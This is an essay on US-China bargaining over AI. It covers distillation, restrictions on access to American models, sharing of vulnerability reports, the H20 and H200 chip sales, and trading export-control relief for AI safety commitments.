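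Beijing gave two somewhat different replies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, and said it was willing to discuss the matter on equal terms.

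The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, which the American agencies also call legitimate and useful in research. The dispute is about permission. Chinese developers publish open-weight models for others to build on, but Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competitors and bars Chinese companies from using it at all.

The ministry also accused Washington of trying to keep other countries from the "inclusive sharing of AI innovation achievements". It was applying the language of benefit sharing to distillation, which Chinese companies already do without asking. Any American offer of access would almost certainly forbid distillation, so China would have to give up a practice it defends as normal to receive the benefit. In the terms of the earlier test, the offer itself would impose part of C, the cost of the commitment, and B would exclude the use of American models that most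 helps Chinese laboratories.

### What each safeguard takes away

An American developer can limit access in several ways, alone or in combination.

| Limit | What it does for the giver | What remains for China |
|---|---|---|
| An older generation | Preserves the American lead | Little that its own models cannot do |
| A narrow purpose, such as medicine | Keeps general abilities out of reach | Some help in fields where Chinese tools are weaker |
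| Monitoring | Helps to detect distillation and misuse | The full model, but an American company can see the requests |
| Slowed or capped use | Makes large-scale copying harder | Enough for small jobs and experiments |
| Revocable access | Provides leverage if China breaks a promise | A service that may stop at any time |

A narrow model would probably be the most valuable of the five to China. A strong American tool for designing drugs could help Chinese patients even if China had better general models, and sharing it would threaten the American lead less than sharing a general model would. But Chinese companies could buy many such products through ordinary trade, so a treaty would add little.

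Monitoring is a bigger drawback for the recipient than the table suggests. A developer that looks for distillation has to examine what customers ask, and Chinese banks and ministries would not want an American company to see their code and documents. An American government department would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company see its own. The September advisory also gives China reason for suspicion, because it recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A Chinese customer that received a poor answer could not easily tell whether the model had made a mistake or the company had weakened the answer on purpose.

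Limits built into a model can also affect people they were not aimed at. According to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic designed some of the restrictions in Claude Fable 5 to keep Chinese laboratories out, but the strongest complaints came from Western researchers, and the company soon made some concessions.

Access to American AI models can end quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order applied to citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American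 firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026) responded to the order in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务,凸显中国构建自主可控人工智能的必要性*, advising Chinese technology chiefs to build systems that do not depend on any single model. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) argued that the order promoted China's open models to the rest of the world.

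A company can accept revocable access if it has a replacement ready. The Singapore subsidiaries presumably bought American models on that basis, since their parent companies make their own. They can use the American models while they have access and go back to Qwen if they lose it. A government has to decide whether revocable access is worth a commitment that it is expected to keep.

Under the earlier test, access becomes less valuable to China as safeguards accumulate. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the newest American model is worth 100 to China and its own models are worth 80. A copy of the model's weights, which Washington could not take back, would have a p of 1 and no cost of dependence, so China would gain 20. Monitored online access to the same model, with a p of 0.5 and a cost of 5 for exposing Chinese data, would be worth 5. If the American model were a generation old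 and also worth 80, China would lose 5 by accepting access on the same terms.

The risk to Washington also decreases from the first version to the last. The first is power-sharing, which few American officials would approve. The last is easy to approve, but China has no reason to concede anything for it. Monitored access to the newest model lies between them and might persuade China to make a small promise, such as to act more effectively against the trade in fraudulent accounts.

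### Tools that find security flaws

Anthropic's Mythos is so good at finding software flaws that the company at first withheld it from the public. Both defenders who want to repair flaws and attackers who want to exploit them can use this ability. China has more to gain from access to a model like Mythos than from ordinary model access because its models were significantly behind the best American ones in cyber skills, as the joint test of Kimi K3 showed. Those skills also matter more to the state than help with programming does, since a rival with a better tool might find a way into Chinese banks or power grids before Chinese engineers knew about the weakness.

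In 2026, a Chinese think-tank representative asked Anthropic for its AI model Mythos. The request was made at a closed meeting in Singapore that the Carnegie Endowment hosted, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. Anthropic refused, and the news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

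That last claim is one side's inference, and an unofficial representative can ask for things a government would not. Still, this is the clearest known case of someone from the Chinese side asking for a particular American model. An informal meeting would also have suited Beijing, because it could find out whether it could get access without appearing to need help.

The US government's June order barring all foreigners from Mythos came partly from fears that a group linked to China had gained access to the model, according to a Semafor report summarised in AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026). Nobody has confirmed the link, and Anthropic said the government had not raised China in their discussions. But if unproven access by one group could help cause such a broad ban, the US looks very unlikely to agree to give China the model.

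Anthropic shares Mythos with selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which it has extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude Chinese companies. An exception for a Chinese bank would be hard to supervise, because a request to find flaws in the bank's own software looks much like a request to find them in someone else's copy of the same program.

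Anthropic could instead run Mythos on code that Chinese organisations submitted. This would avoid giving China direct access to the model, but China would have to give an American company the source code of its important systems and trust it to report every flaw. Beijing would be unlikely to agree to this for sensitive systems.

The more promising offer is to share only what the model finds. An American developer would tell Chinese software makers about flaws in their products, or warn Chinese network operators about flaws in programs that both countries use. This avoids several of the problems with model access:

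- China could check each report, because an engineer can test whether a flaw exists.
- Washington could stop sending new reports but could not take back the old ones.
- China would not have to show the American company its own data or code.

The benefit would still be limited. When open-source developers fix a flaw, anyone can install the update, so China already gets many of the fixes for free. A deal would add earlier warnings and, more importantly, reports about Chinese products, which American defenders have less reason to examine. The deal's value would also shrink as Chinese models became able to find the same flaws, perhaps within a year.

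The hardest part for Washington would be deciding when to warn China about a software flaw. If both countries use the program, a report about the flaw can also help an attacker until it is repaired. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require software makers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so a private warning to a Chinese company would soon reach the government. For shared programs, the safest course would be to send the warning once a repair was ready. This would help China avoid delays in installing it but give little advance notice. Flaws in software used only in China pose less danger to the United States, but American intelligence agencies might object to disclosing them because they could provide a way into Chinese networks.

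China would know this too, and would suspect the Americans of reporting only the flaws they did not want to exploit. It could still accept the reports, because fixing a reported flaw would make its systems safer even if the Americans were hiding others. The United States already shares warnings about satellite collisions with China, and these are similarly useful without much trust. The incident channel agreed in September would suit urgent cases.

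In return, the United States could ask China to report the flaws that Chinese models find in American products. This exchange would suit two countries that both build AI, and neither would have to present itself as receiving aid. The United States could reasonably ask for a promise similar in kind and size to its own, but a limit on Chinese frontier training would be a much larger concession.

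## Did China take the AI chips it was offered?

Chips are a better test of American inducements than models are, because China's shortage of computing power is much worse than its shortage of good models, and because the US has made real offers of chips. It allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025 and of the much stronger H200 that December. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. It kept the H200 out until the summer of 2026, then let in small batches. Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

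### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, and Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), these sales earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Demand rose in January 2025, when DeepSeek released strong models that ran well on the chip. That April, the US Commerce Department banned the H20. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and Chinese companies that had planned their data centres around the chip lost their supplier without warning.

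The department reversed itself in July, and in August the Trump administration agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete".

By then China had its own objections. In July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that might let an outsider track the chips, spy through them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Officials also told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter it reported that November, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls. That was less than 2 percent of the 2024 rate.

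The H20 on its own is a poor test, because China might have turned it down simply for being weak. The H200 was a more serious offer.

### What Washington offered in December 2025

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip if the US government received 25 percent. The H200 was the best AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips in late 2024. It is more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

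The government collects its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China first has to enter the United States, where the importer pays the 25 percent. The other terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls:

- Nvidia may ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
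- The exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- The chips must not go to military users.

Even an applicant that meets all these terms gets only a case-by-case review. The rule's stated purpose is to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Chinese officials could therefore conclude from the offer itself that Washington intended to keep China behind.

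Some American officials also wanted to give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, competition in its home market. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a Georgetown University study of the Chinese debate, adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American software. They made this argument in public, where Beijing could hear it. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks complained that China had worked out the strategy. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

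### From the January block to the first deliveries

In early January 2026, Chinese officials ordered technology companies to pause purchases of the H200, and customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. About a week later, officials said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research labs. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes an instruction to buy the chips only when "necessary". Officials did not define the word, which let Beijing relax the policy later without announcing a change.

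Beijing began approving orders that same month, when it cleared Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy some 400,000 chips. The companies did not buy them, partly because Washington was now also causing delays. By early February the State Department was pressing for tighter terms and a national security review before any customer received a licence.

By mid-May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. Trump said the Chinese had not bought any "because they chose not to. They want to try and develop their own." His explanation left out the American delays, but by then the main obstacle was in Beijing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

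In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to state how many it needed and why, and the total might be below 200,000. One large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts quoted there saw the permission as a temporary fix for a shortage of chips for training new models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

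The first deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Washington would have let each company buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China. Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. This was of little use for training models because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run most of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

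### How 400,000 approvals became a few small deliveries

The published numbers seem to contradict one another, mainly because they count chips at different stages, from when a company wants to buy them to when they are working in a Chinese data centre.

| Number of H200s | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2 million | Expected Chinese demand in 2026 |
| Up to 100,000 per company | What Washington allowed ByteDance and Tencent each to buy |
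| About 400,000 | Orders by three companies that Beijing approved in January |
| Fewer than 200,000 | The total that Beijing was considering in July |
| About 600,000 | Chips in storage in Hong Kong in early November |
| About 10,000 per company | What several large internet companies had received by then |

The last two figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. The approval of 400,000 chips allowed companies to place orders, but they still needed an American licence and then Chinese consent to bring the chips across the border. Small additional quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries.

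The Hong Kong figure is the hardest to believe. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, about a third of the price of a much weaker Nvidia graphics card that Chinese companies were ordering at the same time. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, it would pay for about 96,000. Nvidia had made no such sales to China by May, and deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, so earlier sales cannot account for the difference. Either the stockpile was smaller than the sources said, or many of the chips came through other channels.

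Even 96,000 would be many more than the roughly 10,000 that each of several companies had received, so Chinese customers had probably paid for chips they could not yet use. This makes Bessent's remark on 20 November about "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 misleading. Companies had good reason not to order more while their government held back chips that had already arrived in Hong Kong.

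The stockpile may also be useful to Beijing. Washington would find it much harder to take back chips in Hong Kong than to cancel an export licence, and Beijing can release the chips whenever its AI companies fall too far behind. No Chinese official has described this as the plan, and the stockpile might instead be the result of indecision.

### The Chinese argument over buying

Wang and Delach read Chinese state media and commentary by writers close to policymakers. The case for buying begins with the claim that China has enough engineers and ideas for AI but too little computing power. With fewer good chips, companies take longer to train each model and can serve fewer users. In July 2025 an interview in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then open to China could not meet the needs of models with a trillion parameters. (The Georgetown study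 names the H200, but the chip must have been the H20, since Washington did not allow the H200 until December.)

Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, expressed some support for buying the chips, even though the association's members stand to lose business to Nvidia. He told an interviewer that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research.

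Opponents made four main arguments:

- China would become dependent again. The newspaper Economic Daily argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged, and that companies would still worry about losing their supply. The sudden H20 ban was the obvious example.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when they most needed sales, experience and feedback from users. The same newspaper pointed out that Chinese AI chips had already entered official procurement lists.
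- The chips might contain backdoors. After the regulator's summons, a People's Daily commentary asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its products were safe.
- Buyers would get locked into Nvidia's software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with a system called CUDA, and moving that work to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, costs time and money. Each model built on CUDA makes the next purchase of Nvidia chips more likely.

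The first and last of these correspond to p, the chance that a supply lasts, and D, the harm from becoming dependent, in the earlier test. China has valued self-reliance since Mao, so neither concern is new. But under the software argument, a supplier can also create dependence without threatening anyone, just by selling a product that is convenient to build on. Huang and Sacks hoped the H200 would do this. The Soviet aid of the 1950s does not illustrate this kind of dependence well.

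Officials' actions are better evidence of what decided the policy than articles in party newspapers, which show only the arguments the government was willing to print. Officials planned to keep the H200 away from the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure, which fits a fear of backdoors. But they let ByteDance and Tencent use the chip, which they probably would not have done if they thought every H200 was a tool for American spies.

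Most of the other restrictions protected Chinese chipmakers. Officials considered requiring each buyer of H200s to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips. They wanted companies to use H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, which is running a finished model for its users. This would preserve a large market for Huawei and its domestic rivals while giving AI laboratories some help where they needed it most.

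Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese officials refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although their networks were clearly better than China's UnionPay. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over the exclusion in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026. If Beijing sees chips the same way, it will accept slower AI progress for some years to build a strong chip industry. The comparison is imperfect because a slightly worse payment card does little harm to national power, whereas a country that falls behind in AI for several years may find it hard to recover.

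### Companies wanted the chips more than the state did

Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s in January, if their government agreed. Black-market prices indicate that companies still wanted them in the autumn. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Washington had made the H200 legal to sell during that year, so by then Beijing was mainly responsible for the shortage, not the American ban.

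Besides performance, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have a commercial reason to prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI, so buying its chips would make them depend on a rival for their most important equipment.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy large numbers of the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful Nvidia card that meets the American limits and does not need the special licence that the H200 does. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that orders from all of China had passed 6 million, twice what Nvidia could supply worldwide in 2027. Nvidia told some customers to expect only 5 to 10 percent of their orders.

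Such orders exaggerate demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. But demand has grown since mid-2025, when Chinese companies avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for its performance. After Nvidia discontinued that card, its price in China doubled. The companies want the new card mainly for inference, the work that Beijing would like Chinese chips to do. Commercial shipments should begin in early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether officials will let the cards in.

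A company and its government can apply the earlier test to the same chip and get different answers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a supply of H200s is worth 100, the best alternative is worth 50, and the supply has an even chance of lasting. The expected gain over the alternative is 25. A company might put the harm from dependence at 5, since it can switch suppliers later at some expense. It would then gain 20 by buying. The government also has to count the damage to Chinese chipmakers. If it puts the total harm at 30, it would lose 5 from the same purchase.

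If demand for computing power grows so fast that the alternative is worth only 30, the expected gain rises to 35 and the government comes out 5 ahead. Something like this seems to have happened in July, when fast-growing demand helped persuade officials to allow some purchases. They also kept the quantities small, which limited the damage to Chinese chipmakers.

MERICS analyst Wendy Chang calls the January approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the country's leading AI companies still needed Nvidia. Brookings took the opposite view in June, saying that American companies had permanently lost the Chinese market. Three weeks later Beijing began to allow purchases, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips in one quarter. But that was small next to Nvidia's total revenue of $96 billion in the previous quarter, and the sales did not last. Beijing treated the H200 as a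 supplement that it could ration. That gives Washington some leverage, but much less than Chinese companies' demand for the chips would suggest.

### Rented chips and the November rules

Chinese companies also had less need to import chips while they could rent them abroad. Operators of data centres in Singapore and Malaysia bought Nvidia hardware and rented it to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Officials in Beijing could therefore keep chips out of China while Chinese laboratories continued to use them.

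Brookings considered this trade too small to show that China depended on American chips. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the delays Moonshot expected if it lost its overseas computing power.

Washington began to restrict the overseas route in the spring. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, describe Commerce Department guidance of 31 May clarifying that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Under the January rule, the department would normally refuse such licences. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore find it hard to buy the chips but could still rent them.

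The rule of 16 November addressed chip rental by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also adds licensing requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of chips reaching unauthorised users. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives an effective date 90 days later, in February 2027.

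Politics in Washington had turned against the chip trade by then. Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier, after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were proposing that Congress review licences for chip sales to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never before seen the export-control bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

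On 17 November Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. The new rule concerned overseas data centres and did not ban the H200. Three days later Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. Beijing's refusal to admit large shipments is the most obvious explanation for Nvidia's decision, but the company may also have wanted to avoid further trouble in Washington.

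The November rule should make each imported chip worth more to China, but it also gives Chinese officials another reason to doubt the supply. After the H20 ban, the government's doubts about supply outweighed the chip's value, so it turned down the H20 when Washington offered it again. China's shortage of computing power was worse by the end of 2026, so it may respond differently this time.

### What the sales did not test

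Buyers would have paid full price for the H20 and H200, plus any of Washington's share that Nvidia passed on. A benefit-sharing agreement might provide chips at a discount or for free, but this would probably not have changed the outcome, because Chinese companies were willing to pay and the Chinese government's objections had little to do with price. Free chips would have hurt Huawei's sales more than full-price ones.

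The age of the chips may have mattered more. When Trump offered the H200, it was one generation behind Nvidia's best, Blackwell, and Nvidia planned to release another generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Chinese buyers clearly value Blackwell chips much more than H200s. In October, a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan on the black market, over three times as much as an H200 server. Beijing might have admitted more chips if they had been new enough to close the gap with American laboratories, but it would still have worried about dependence and its own chipmakers. Washington has shown no sign of making such an offer.

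Neither sale required an AI safety commitment from the Chinese government. The American conditions were meant to protect American customers, keep the chips from military users and identify who had access to them. They placed some burdens on the companies, but required almost nothing of the Chinese state. In the terms of the test, C was close to zero. Beijing still accepted only a small part of what was available, so it would hardly make a safety promise to get large numbers of H200s. The small batches it accepted show that it values some chips, but not how much it would concede for them.

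The offers were also easy to withdraw. Washington could deny any application under the January policy or change the policy without consulting Beijing, and it had banned the H20 the same way. A signed agreement that fixed the number of chips for several years, with compensation if deliveries stopped, would partly answer China's objection about dependence, but no American government has offered China one.

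## Could relief from chip and equipment controls buy AI safety commitments?

A "chips for safety" deal would tie relief from export controls to Chinese commitments on AI safety, which the H200 sales did not do. In November 2023, Xi pressed Biden in person to lift controls on sensitive equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A year later in Lima, he said that "small yard, high fences" was not a policy for a major country, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. The phrase echoed the Biden administration's description of its plan to restrict a few technologies tightly.

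Easing the controls could probably persuade China to accept a modest commitment that outsiders can check, such as a limit on publishing models with dangerous hacking skills. It is unlikely to persuade China to accept inspections of data centres or a cap on training. In return for either of those, China would probably want chipmaking equipment, and even the American officials who favour selling chips have reasons to keep the equipment controls.

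### Five kinds of relief

Most of the dates below come from a history of the controls in The Wire China.

| Relief | Current American restriction | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Limits since October 2022, with case-by-case licences for the H200 since January 2026 | More computing power right away |
| High-bandwidth memory | Tighter limits since December 2024 | Parts to complete more Chinese AI chips |
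| Chipmaking equipment | Limits since October 2022, extended in December 2024 to more machines made abroad | Greater capacity to make its own chips |
| Removal from blacklists | Licence requirements for listed companies, including Huawei since 2019 | Easier purchases for those companies |
| A promise of no new controls | No such promise | More dependable supplies |

High-bandwidth memory sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI developer Anthropic, lists China's inability to make this memory at scale among the main weaknesses of its chip industry.

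Companies on the Entity List, the main US blacklist, need a licence to buy American technology. In September 2025 the US government extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended this extension, known as the Affiliates Rule, that November.

Equipment is the hardest of the five for Washington to offer alone. Five companies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments reluctantly joined the controls in January 2023, after the United States had gone ahead without them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at Biden's National Security Council, called equipment their "foundation" in the Council on Foreign Relations' recorded debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

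An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment distinguishes three possible goals of international AI policy: control, promotion and leverage. Control and leverage conflict here, because Washington can bargain only with restrictions it is willing to lift. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note, draws a similar distinction between "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's own chip production, and "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. Equipment controls are foundational, while the controls on chip-design software that Washington imposed and then withdrew in 2025 were transactional.

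US officials have disagreed about whether chip controls should be negotiable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". When the Trump administration lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, officials claimed for the first time that they had always intended the ban as a bargaining chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent called the subsequent revenue-sharing arrangement a "beta test" that the administration could extend to other industries.

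### Why equipment is worth more to China than chips

Imported chips give Chinese laboratories computing power but take customers from Huawei, whereas imported chipmaking machines help Chinese factories make Huawei's chips. The earlier test, p(B − A) − D, shows how much this difference can matter. The numbers are again invented, and the chip column repeats the earlier example of a Chinese government deciding whether to admit H200s.

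| | Finished chips | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| B, value while the supply lasts | 100 | 100 |
| A, value of what China can get anyway | 50 | 50 |
| p, chance that the benefit lasts | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D, cost of dependence | 30 | 15 |
| p(B − A) − D | −5 | 20 |

Relief on equipment is more likely than relief on chips to bring a lasting benefit, because a factory can keep making chips on its machines for years after deliveries stop. The benefit is still far from certain to last, since the machines need spare parts and servicing from abroad. Dependence on foreign equipment is also less harmful than dependence on foreign chips, but it still does some harm because foreign machines compete with those of Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC.

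With these numbers, China should refuse the chips even if Washington asks for nothing in return. It should accept the equipment in exchange for any commitment whose burden on it is less than 20. The real gap may be wider, because China has made little progress on the most difficult machines. If A were only 20 for equipment, the gain would rise to 41.

China's purchases support the same conclusion. While Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20, American equipment makers were still doing a lot of business in China wherever the rules allowed, according to a source quoted by The Wire China.

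The same qualities make equipment the worst thing for Washington to give up. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire gave the 4 percent figure as his own estimate in the debate, so these are probably not two independent sources. Rhodium Group found estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips to more than 700,000. But if Huawei's output is anywhere near 4 percent of Nvidia's, the equipment controls are holding back most of what China would otherwise make. Lifting them would permanently raise A and make every later American offer of chips worth less.

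Officials who want to sell chips to China also have a reason to keep the equipment controls, because a stronger Huawei would defeat their plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Rhodium Group therefore expected the Trump administration to keep the equipment controls while relaxing the chip rules. In August 2025 the administration tightened the equipment controls, requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to send machines to their own Chinese factories.

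High-bandwidth memory would be a compromise. Selling it to China would help Huawei finish more chips rather than compete with those chips, so D would be lower than for Nvidia chips. Washington could also stop shipments, although China has stockpiled this memory before. Memory is scarce everywhere, which is a drawback for the United States. McGuire says AI chips already use so much of it that phones, televisions and computers have become more expensive.

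### Mallaby's case for a trade

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but now thinks they have failed. In an interview with The Wire China shortly before the May 2026 summit, he said removing or loosening them would be a "sweetener" worth considering for a safety agreement. He would not lift them without getting something in return.

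Mallaby's main fear is an open-weight model with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos. Criminals could download it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody could switch it off. An American ban on publishing such models would achieve little if Chinese companies kept publishing them. But he argues that if both countries agreed to a ban, the rest of the world would have to follow, because no other country has its own complete supply of AI technology. He also argues that the US and China would not have to trust each other fully, since Washington reached nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union in the same period that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba.

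Mallaby thinks the United States would give up little by easing the controls, because they have left China only about six months behind. This weakens his own proposal, because if the controls barely slow China down, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. A trade makes sense only if relief is worth more to Beijing than the controls are to Washington. That could be true of some items, such as chips for serving ordinary customers, but he does not show that it is true of the controls as a whole.

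His evidence that China would be interested is also thin. He had about 30 conversations on AI over eight days and was surprised by how often people raised safety without prompting. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted little except acceleration. One of the companies he visited, Huawei, has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the controls are unnecessary.

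If Washington does want to trade relief from its controls for safety commitments, it should do so while the controls still have value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that their value is fading, because smugglers get around them and developers are learning to do more with less computing power. AI Frontiers similarly argues that the controls are only delaying China's progress. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the ChinAI newsletter, adds that the controls may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry.

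McGuire expects the opposite. The computing power needed to train a leading model keeps rising, and he thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough at home to train one in a reasonable time. Anthropic also argues that better methods can't replace chips, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that produce them.

Events in late 2026 support McGuire's view of the near future. The gap between the best American and Chinese models grew, and Chinese companies expected longer waits between releases as they lost access to foreign chips. The prediction about an independent Chinese chip industry covers a longer period and could still come true. American leverage may therefore be greatest over the next few years, which is a reason not to give it away now or save it indefinitely.

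### Would a larger American lead make a deal easier?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire wants the US to limit talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through tighter controls. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, so it would use negotiations to get technology and then break its promises. He writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and that they blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union.

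McGuire rejects both loosening the controls in the hope that China keeps its word and waiting for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. He estimates that if the United States instead closed every loophole, its AI lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on its own in exchange.

Anthropic takes a similar position. It wants Washington to block smuggling, close off foreign data centres and tighten the equipment controls. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants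 to restrict, so it would gain commercially from this policy. Bessent also links talks to the American lead. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

The nuclear record is mixed on whether a large lead helps secure agreements. McGuire cites the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963, which came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. But the first treaty limits on those missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Moscow rejected the American plan for international control.

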